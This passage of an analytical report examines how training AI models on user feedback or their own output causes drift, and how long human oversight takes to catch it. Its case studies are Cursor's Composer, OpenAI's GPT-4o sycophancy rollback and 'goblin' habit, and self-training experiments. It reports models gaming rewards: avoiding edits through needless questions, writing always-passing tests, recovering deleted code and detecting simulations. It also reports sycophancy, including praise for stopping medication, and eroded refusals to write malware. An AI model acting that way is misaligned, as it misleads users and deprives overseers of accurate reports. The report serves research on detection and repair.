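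In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so this habit was harder to recognise as a fault than a broken command. But a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward until the editing rate stabilised. They have not published either the old or the new formula.

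The solver-and-auditor experiment produced a similar failure when the auditor stopped writing tests because declining was safe. Tab's reward also makes it safe to offer no suggestion, but the programmer can then keep typing. When Composer responds to a requested edit with an unnecessary question, the programmer loses time.

Asking too many questions can even improve the measured quality of Composer's edits. Suppose Composer receives 80 easy requests, for which users keep 95% of its edits, and 20 risky ones, for which they keep half. Users then keep 86 of 100 edits. If Composer asks a question instead of editing in half of the risky cases, it makes 90 edits and users keep 81, or 90%. The rate rises by four percentage points although the model is no better at programming. Cursor has not said whether it tested Composer 1.5 before or after the repair, so the 2.28% gain in that test is easier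 to interpret alongside the editing rate.

### Fast updates and slow repairs

In both cases, the loop trained the model on a faulty reward. The weights could change every five hours, but the reward changed only after people had noticed a strange pattern, found its cause and rewritten the rule. Jackson and colleagues do not report how long this took. If it took three days, the loop could have released 14 more versions trained on the same faulty reward. Once the new rule was ready, the fast loop helped, because a model trained with the new rule could reach users within hours.

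Five hours is the oversight delay only for faults that the reward already penalises. For other faults, the delay also includes the time people need to detect, diagnose and repair them. Faster weight updates shorten only the repair, and they let the model drift further while people detect and diagnose the fault.

Human repair plays the same role in Composer's simulated training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how the team watched for new behaviours during training and occasionally added rewards to counter them. At one point the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments. It also stopped using most of its tools and did everything through the terminal.

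AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) summarises a 2026 conference talk in which Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, drew a related distinction between an outer and an inner loop. In the outer loop, the company uses users' ratings and comments, its own engineers' complaints, and comparisons between versions to design better tests and harder training tasks. The inner loop then trains the model on those tasks. The tests now cover when an agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust the user's decision, a judgement that the faulty edit reward had distorted.

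### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since a model can exploit any flaw in the data collection, the conversion of behaviour into rewards or the reward itself. But they argue that a model is less likely to get away with it. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and react badly if it isn't. They therefore see each attempted hack as a bug report. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it produces a better model "by definition".

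Neither of their own cases met that condition. Users were present throughout, but the pipeline discarded the evidence of broken calls and the reward did not penalise missing edits, so the engineers still had to find the faults. Users' annoyance can help only if it affects the reward or reaches someone who can change it.

The claim is more convincing for failures that users notice quickly. A programmer will soon reject code that crashes, and a model cannot easily use the same trick to fool thousands of programmers working on different projects. Live training also removes the opportunity to cheat in a simulated environment. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano said the model can sometimes tell when it is in one and then tries tricks that raise its reward.

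User feedback is less useful for catching faults that take longer to appear. A security hole may stay in a project unnoticed for months, and if edits are judged by whether their code persists, the one that introduced the hole would count as a success. A simulation with thorough hidden tests might catch the hole sooner. Users may also reward behaviour that pleases them but doesn't serve them well. When a hack produces a "bug report" in live training, some users have already received the bad work.

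Developers also have ways to find cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an outside software library. AI-based monitoring tools helped the team find and diagnose both cases.

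### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues expected agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would become rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished task instead of a single edit.

Longer tasks would make the five-hour cycle hard to maintain. If a task takes eight hours, Cursor will have replaced the model version that started the task before the user sees the result. Cursor would then have to train on feedback about an old version or slow the cycle down. Cassano said in the interview that the team was shortening the cycle while it worked out the right training settings, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew.

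Clearer feedback may not fully make up for having less of it. Suppose a programmer who used to judge 30 edits a day now judges three finished tasks. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, so for the average to be equally precise, each judgement of a task would need about a third of the random error in each judgement of an edit.

It is also hard to tell from a verdict on a long task which step was responsible. Early game-playing programs had to match a rating to one of several actions in the previous second, whereas a coding agent may have taken hundreds of actions over several hours. Cursor described this problem when it released Composer 2.5. A model that calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of valid calls may still finish the task, so the mistake barely affects the final reward.

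To fix this, the company inserted a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and measured how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model, without the hint, to move towards those probabilities at that point only. This corrects a particular step without waiting for a user to object, but a person or a program has to identify the mistake first.

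Cursor's later accounts confirm the move to longer tasks, but it is unclear whether the company still updates its model from live user behaviour. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, with reinforcement learning weighted towards problems that take many hours. Cursor did not mention five-hour updates in either announcement, nor did Robinson in the talk.

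## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, withdrawn after three days

Like Cursor with Composer, OpenAI has trained a model on its users' reactions. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user told it about a plan to stop taking medication, its reply began "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025).

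About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first account of the incident. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

### Detection, decision and repair

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reached all users |
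| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitored usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began a rollback, returning users to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback was complete for free users, with paid users to follow |

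The Tuesday entry comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Fortune quoted.

The delay in oversight consisted of the time taken to detect the fault, decide to act and correct it. After the release, detection took about two days and the decision took hours at most. The prompt change partly fixed the fault for users that night, and the full fix began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

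These figures count from the release, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had already said that the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version, which employees called HH, was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Team members set up a discussion channel about its sycophancy, but OpenAI released HH anyway because its test results were good. People had therefore detected the fault before the general release, and the harmful delay was in deciding to act on it. Faster monitoring after the release could have shortened the incident but not prevented it.

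### How user ratings may have tipped the balance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves. The company tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one update.

The April update included changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

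Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, while user ratings put the candid reply 0.4 points lower. A third signal, for up-to-date information, scores both replies equally.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user ratings | Weight of third signal | Candid reply's lead |
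|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.09 |
| 65% | 0% | 35% | 0.20 |
| 35% | 30% | 35% | −0.02 |

Either new signal alone leaves the candid reply ahead. With both, the flattering reply wins, and training makes flattery more common.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that the company's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account gives the weights or describes retraining the model without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

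Later research supports the suspicion about memory. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages that called for some correction or disagreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### Frequent checks that measured approval

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, had experts talk to it, checked its safety and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of people. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's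 published rules for its models discouraged it, but nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for it.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, HH stood out among a handful of candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Choosing a model this way is like best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, so it can favour a flattering version even if training uses no user ratings.

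People rate a reply just after reading it, before they know whether the advice was good. Someone praised for stopping their medication may give the reply a thumbs-up that evening and fall ill a month later, but the rating still counts in the reply's favour. OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

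Collecting the same ratings faster would not have helped, and could have made things worse. As with the biased judge in Model A, more ratings reduce random error but leave the bias in place. Suppose users approve of 70% of candid replies and 75% of flattering ones that are no more useful. With 100 ratings of each kind, the random error in the difference is about 6 points, which could hide the preference for flattery. With 10,000 of each, the error is about 0.6 points, so the preference is clear and training can reliably reinforce flattery.

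How strongly people favour agreement depends on who they are and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human comparisons of AI replies. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they prefer, the winning reply was more validating than the losing one in 28% of cases and less validating in 20%. This gap of about 9 points grew to 23 when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. On such claims, annotators in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, favoured the less validating reply by 2 points. ChatGPT's raters are probably more like the Chatbot Arena voters, because they also judge which replies they like.

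More flattery does not always increase approval, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions about things like investments and donations, in most cases after talking to a chatbot. Participants rated a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than an ordinary one on a five-point scale, and were slightly less willing to use it again. But the ordinary chatbot also gave 63% more arguments for a user's initial inclination than against it. User ratings might therefore discourage extreme flattery but leave a model biased toward what users already think.

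The experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether sycophancy causes harm. Advice from the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although most experts had expected it to push them apart. Its replies contained useful information as well as validation. The more sycophantic chatbot lost most of this benefit. The tasks did not include the personal crises that worried OpenAI.

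Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some of ChatGPT's most vocal users objected as soon as HH was public. One tested it by proposing a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea had potential. Such complaints identified the fault more directly than a change in average ratings could have.

### What a rollback can and cannot undo

A rollback is a quick repair because the company can return to a model it has already run, without first finding the cause of the fault or training a new version. OpenAI spread the rollback over about a day to keep the service stable. A rollback also avoids the risk of overcorrection in Model A, because it restores a version whose behaviour people have already seen.

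A rollback removes only the drift that came after the restored version. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG by employees, which was also too sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model's personality annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it had improved at maths, science and coding, and going back further would have lost those gains.

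Suppose, as an illustration, that the drift was 1 before GG, 4 in GG and 10 in HH. Returning to GG removes 60% of the drift. Returning to the version before GG removes 90%, but also discards everything useful that GG had learned. The longer drift goes unnoticed, the more improvements a rollback discards. A rollback helps even less when drift persists across several versions, as OpenAI's "goblin" habit later did.

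Correcting the sycophancy in GG took much longer than withdrawing HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, and Altman asked colleagues to investigate. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later stated that such changes have less effect than further training. GPT-5, a less validating model, replaced GPT-4o as the default on 7 August, 100 days after the rollback reached free users and more than four months after GG's release. The Times investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but does not link each case to a version of the model.

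A rollback also does not change the training method. If OpenAI had trained its next update with the same mix of rewards, the sycophancy could have returned. Fortune (2025) cited an expert view that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paid users. The comparison was with the GPT-4o then in service rather than the withdrawn April version, so the improvement went beyond undoing the April update.

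These measures resemble the training reward, as Composer's live results do, so outside tests matter more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one in which psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

### Promised changes and later measurements

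OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as grounds to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. This addresses the decision to release HH. The company also planned to test for sycophancy before each release and to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase, so that it could detect faults earlier.

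OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should reduce the bias in the signal, but it increases the delay. If a company waits three months to learn whether advice helped someone, it may have released several more versions by then. Long-term satisfaction is therefore more useful for checking whether the quick signals are reliable than for catching a bad update in its first few days.

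OpenAI's later publications show some of the testing it had promised. In October 2025, it added a test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which had not been part of its release process in May. It also reported 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations after working with more than 170 mental health experts. A year later, it published a separate safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to two existing models. The report includes a section on cases that users had flagged. By contrast, OpenAI had not announced the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle.

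The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

The industry as a whole shows little sign of improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. The trend since 2024 was −0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian-language *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, reports a less favourable result from Stanford, where researchers retested 50 known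 quirks on 20 models from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with users.

Sycophancy rates also vary widely by subject. In a 2026 study of people seeking personal guidance from its model Claude, which Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test made up mostly of factual questions could therefore miss much of the sycophancy.

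These studies do not all measure the same thing. Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments, while Anthropic used a classifier to look for signs such as whether the model was willing to push back and whether its praise was in proportion to merit. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that researchers were not checking them against how people perceive the replies. The large reduction OpenAI found on its own test is therefore compatible with a flat trend on another group's test.

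## OpenAI's "goblin" habit, which outlasted several model versions

From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) quotes ChatGPT describing the conversion of a PowerPoint file as "just a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had released several versions with the habit and had begun training another, so it had no recent version without the habit to roll back to. The habit was harmless, but OpenAI investigated it closely and published its findings.

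### From the first count to an explanation

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | After releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% |
| By mid-March 2026 | OpenAI and its users noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4 |
| Mid-March 2026 | OpenAI retired "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose for ChatGPT |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 came out, with more creature words than GPT-5.4 |
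| 29 April 2026 | OpenAI published its explanation |

Most of these dates and figures come from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). GPT-5.5's release date comes from the developer guide *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* (2026).

OpenAI made the November count partly by luck. Staff were already checking GPT-5.1's verbal tics because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. No test score or training metric had pointed to the problem. "Goblin" was now 2.75 times as common as before, but it was still rare enough that OpenAI was not alarmed.

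OpenAI retired Nerdy about four months after that count, and released at least two more models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in between. Diagnosis took only part of that time, because OpenAI began its second investigation only after GPT-5.4 had made the habit more obvious. It was reasonable in November to leave a rare, harmless word alone, but repeating the count with each new model would have been a useful warning. In Model B, where drift causes more drift, a small but growing drift matters more than a larger, stable one.

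### Tracing the habit to one personality

The Nerdy personality was a system prompt that told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy", playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that if the habit came from a general internet fashion, the mentions would have been more evenly spread. According to *ChatGPT goblins*, a newsletter article, mentions under Nerdy rose about 40-fold (3,881%) between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

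OpenAI then looked for a reward that could explain the pattern. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare the model's outputs during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

A creature metaphor is an easy way to sound playful, so training may have rewarded it as a sign of the right style. Even a weak preference could have been enough. If each update raised the odds of a creature word by 5% (an invented figure), the odds would be about 130 times as high after 100 updates.

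### How goblins reached ordinary answers

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 2% to 6%, the rate without it might triple from 0.02% to 0.06%. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so training on one prompt can change responses to others.

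A habit does not always spread this way. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt and tested them under others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed with it, and the rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under the other prompts. Across 120 trained models and four behaviours, including reward hacking and sycophancy, habits tended to spread further when the model's internal activity under the training prompt was more like its activity with no system prompt.

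The model's earlier training also mattered. The researchers compared a model that learned the habit only under a persona prompt with one that had first learned it with no system prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three choices of prompt.

| Training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
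| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68% rate was already present after the first stage. The second stage used only the persona prompt, but it still raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 points. The same training on a fresh model had almost no effect under those other prompts. So rewarding a habit in one setting may strengthen it everywhere once it is part of a model's ordinary behaviour. The experiment trained models on example answers that all mentioned goblins, which is a much blunter method than OpenAI's reward.

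OpenAI describes a way in which the habit could have entered ordinary behaviour:

1. The Nerdy reward favoured a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers contained creature words.
3. The model produced those words more often during training.
4. OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers.
5. The fine-tuned model used the words more readily, including in answers that might later become examples themselves.

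A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

These findings make the loop plausible but don't show how much it contributed. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which is consistent with it picking up the habit from its training data. But its training began before OpenAI found the faulty reward, so the reward may also have reinforced the habit directly. Separating the two effects would require training a version on the same data with the creature examples removed, and OpenAI reports no such test.

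### Corrections to the prompt, the reward and the data

Retiring Nerdy removed the prompt under which creature words were most common, and GPT-5.4 used them less. At best this could eliminate about two thirds of the "goblin" mentions, because the rest came from responses generated without that prompt.

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. This model needed a different patch, so the company added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica report that TidBITS quotes.

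An instruction like this takes effect as soon as the company adds it, but it doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the creatures back. The instruction works only where the company applies it. According to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, the comparison site Arena did not use it, and the site's operators reported that GPT-5.5's creature words were easy to see in their traffic.

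Even where a prompt applies, it may only partly suppress what training has taught. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them when it had no system prompt. A prompt telling it to refuse cut the rate to 26%, but the model had accepted none before this training. In another experiment, reinforcement learning taught a model to cheat on programming problems by writing its own test that always passed. It cheated on 50% of problems under the prompt used in training, and on 54% under a prompt that told it not to. A prompt is therefore a weak stopgap for a behaviour that could do serious harm.

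OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creature words. This stops further training from strengthening the habit, but it does not penalise the habit or undo the changes already made to the weights. The habit can therefore persist, as Composer's broken commands did.

OpenAI also filtered out training data that contained creature words. This was necessary because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy its examples, even if the reward that first encouraged a habit is gone. If 1% of the examples mention a goblin for no good reason, the new model will learn to do so in roughly 1% of similar answers.

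A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the reward and the data interact. Suppose each model writes 80% of the next model's fine-tuning examples, the other 20% contain no goblins, and the faulty reward triples the share of answers with a goblin. Each generation then multiplies that share by 0.8 × 3, or 2.4. A habit that starts in 0.1% of answers reaches 1.4% after three generations. The table shows the next three generations if the developers intervene at that point with a single run of a filter that catches 95% of the goblin examples.

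| Correction | Next model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 8.0% | 19% |
| Filter the data, keep the reward | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.96% |
| Remove the reward, keep the data | 1.1% | 0.88% | 0.71% |
| Do both | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The habit grows back if the developers filter the data but keep the reward. Removing only the reward makes it fade by just a fifth per generation, so it takes 11 generations to fall by 90%. Starting each round from the base model, the safest choice in Wolf and colleagues' simulated experiment, would not help here, because the old examples would teach the new model the same habit. The broader effects of training models on their own output depend on how developers select and mix the data.

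The new reward rules and the filter could not take effect until the next training run. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so in the terms of Models A and B, the correction was at least one more round late. OpenAI could have stopped that run and restarted it with clean data, as Beren Millidge's proposal to pause between rounds would suggest, but that would have been excessive for a verbal tic. If the habit were dangerous, a developer in the same position would have to choose between discarding expensive training and relying on a patch.

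A safeguard that works before anyone has diagnosed a fault would avoid some of this delay. Zhao and colleagues tested a penalty that developers can apply without knowing which habit will appear. It discourages training under one prompt from changing how the model answers with no system prompt. They trained two models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", because the habit normally spreads widely from that prompt to others. The penalty cut the rate under other prompts from 39% to 4.5% in the smaller model and from 51% to 6% in the larger one, without weakening the habit under the training prompt. But it would not stop a habit from entering later through reused examples if developers train on those examples without the original prompt.

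### How easy the habit was to measure

OpenAI could search millions of conversations for a word, which made this drift unusually easy to count. Sycophancy has no such marker.

The goblin habit was easy to miss in a small sample. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* described an hour of experiments with five GPT models, with most experiments repeated ten times. When asked for a favourite word that begins with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten, while GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 also never mentioned goblins when asked ten times what it would like to discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure. The author took the results as evidence that the habit did not come from training on human feedback, and suspected that coding prompts sometimes brought it out. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's investigation pointed to a training reward.

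These tests probably missed the habit for two reasons. First, it showed up mainly in metaphors, often in longer work, and a direct question about a word or a creature does not call for a metaphor. Second, ten answers are too few to detect something rare. If one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, ten answers will contain none 99% of the time, and a tester would need about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

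Word counts can also understate a habit that shows up in other words or in drawings. If OpenAI had searched only for "goblin" and "gremlin", its filter would have left examples mentioning raccoons and pigeons in the data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows a drawing made of text characters that GPT-5.5 produced when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked for a unicorn. The drawing looks more like a goblin, and a filter for creature words would not catch it.

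### Whether the habit disappeared

On 5 May 2026, nearly a week after OpenAI's explanation, TidBITS reported that goblins had suddenly started appearing throughout a long ChatGPT conversation about a presentation. The writer responded by adding "And don't mention goblins!" to the instructions that ChatGPT applied to every chat. The report does not name the model, but GPT-5.5 would probably mention goblins, since OpenAI had cleaned the data too late for its training.

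Whether cleaning the data worked depends on how often models trained on it mention creatures, and there is little public evidence on this. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed research, company documents and user reports up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. That September, OpenAI published side-by-side examples of better writing from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with less stock terminology and awkward phrasing. The examples show what the company was aiming for, but not how often any particular tic occurs. OpenAI could settle the question by repeating its November 2025 count on its current models, using the longer list of creatures.

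## Models retrained on their own output, with and without corrective data

When OpenAI reused outputs between GPT versions, its staff were still watching the models and could remove the causes of the "goblin" habit. Some researchers have built loops that involve no human judgement once they are running. A model writes its own exercises, software marks the answers, and the model trains on the results. These loops show how far behaviour moves when nobody intervenes. Experiments that add outside data show how much correction a loop needs and what drawbacks the correction has.

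### Safety under self-training

In Absolute-Zero, a self-training method from 2025, one model writes programming puzzles and then solves them. Software runs the code to check each answer. The model receives one reward for correct answers and another for writing puzzles it can learn from.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared four versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, before and after this training. They sent each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and a classifier judged whether the replies were safe. They also asked the two coding models for 160 pieces of malicious software.

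| Model | Safe replies, before | Safe replies, after | Malware refused, before | Malware refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion | 64.0% | 59.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% | 57.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% | 63.5% | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% | 60.8% | 32.5% | 5.0% |

The share of safe replies fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. A fall of 4.5 points is 18 replies out of 400, so chance could explain part of any single result. But all four models also gave fewer safe replies to two other sets of harmful requests, with falls of 2.7 to 11.6 points. Refusals to write malware almost disappeared, perhaps because self-training had rewarded the models for writing code on every puzzle.

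To see when the decline happened, the researchers retrained two of the models for 200 steps, testing them every 10. The smoothed results fell gradually, with no sudden break. People who checked such a loop periodically would therefore have some warning.

The same study tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks chosen to address its recent failures. The agent completed an unsafe action in 39.5% of 140 risky tasks before self-training and 55.3% after. When asked to hide a horrific picture in a video to frighten viewers on social media, the original agent refused, while the self-trained agent started editing.

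Shao and colleagues stress that safety declined even when the self-written data contained nothing openly harmful. They suggest the reason may be that developers add safety late in training, so its effects are shallow and later training easily undoes them. They did not train a comparison model for as long on human-written exercises, so their experiments do not show that self-written data caused the decline. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-made tasks also erodes safety, as the replay experiments below show. In both kinds of training, nothing rewards the model for refusing a harmful request. Absolute-Zero has an excellent check on whether code works, but it does not check what the code is for.

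The researchers tried one repair, which was to give the smaller general model a short course of safety training after its self-training. This raised its safe replies from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% at the start. The model recovered 13 of the 18 safe replies it had lost, a correction strength of about 72%.

### Drift through memory

An agent can also drift while its weights stay the same if it consults a record of its past results. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool for mathematics. They then gave it rounds of easy problems, adding its past choices and rewards to the prompt, and tested it on hard problems after each round.

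Using the tool lost the model 0.7 units, and reasoning without it lost 0.2. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, so the tool was worth using there if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. On easy problems the model could usually do without it. After five rounds, the model's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. A version without the special training ended at 50.3%, so the training had become a disadvantage.

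Drift through memory can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. Since the previous test, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. More frequent tests would have revealed the failure sooner, but the earlier results showed no trend to predict the failure from.

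Memory is easier to repair than weights, because developers can delete it. They may want to keep the useful parts, though, and milder corrections work less well than deletion. Shao and colleagues had a large coding model collect lessons from three rounds of software repairs. With those lessons in its prompt, the model refused 54.4% of requests for malware, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat the lessons as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss.

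### Whether the decline is inevitable

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim. (Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.) They argue that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it was at the start. The argument has five steps:

1. Human safety standards define an ideal distribution of outputs, and the agents begin with some information about it.
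2. In an isolated system, each version of the agents depends only on the version before. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, information about the human standard then cannot increase from one version to the next.
3. Each round trains on a limited sample of N outputs. A safe behaviour that occurs with probability p is absent from the sample with probability (1 − p)^N.
4. If the sample contains neither the behaviour nor anything similar, training does nothing to maintain it, and it becomes rarer.
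5. The outputs therefore move away from the ideal, because unsafe ones become more common or safe ones become less varied.

The third step is sound, and the effect can be large. If a behaviour appears in one output in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of not containing it.

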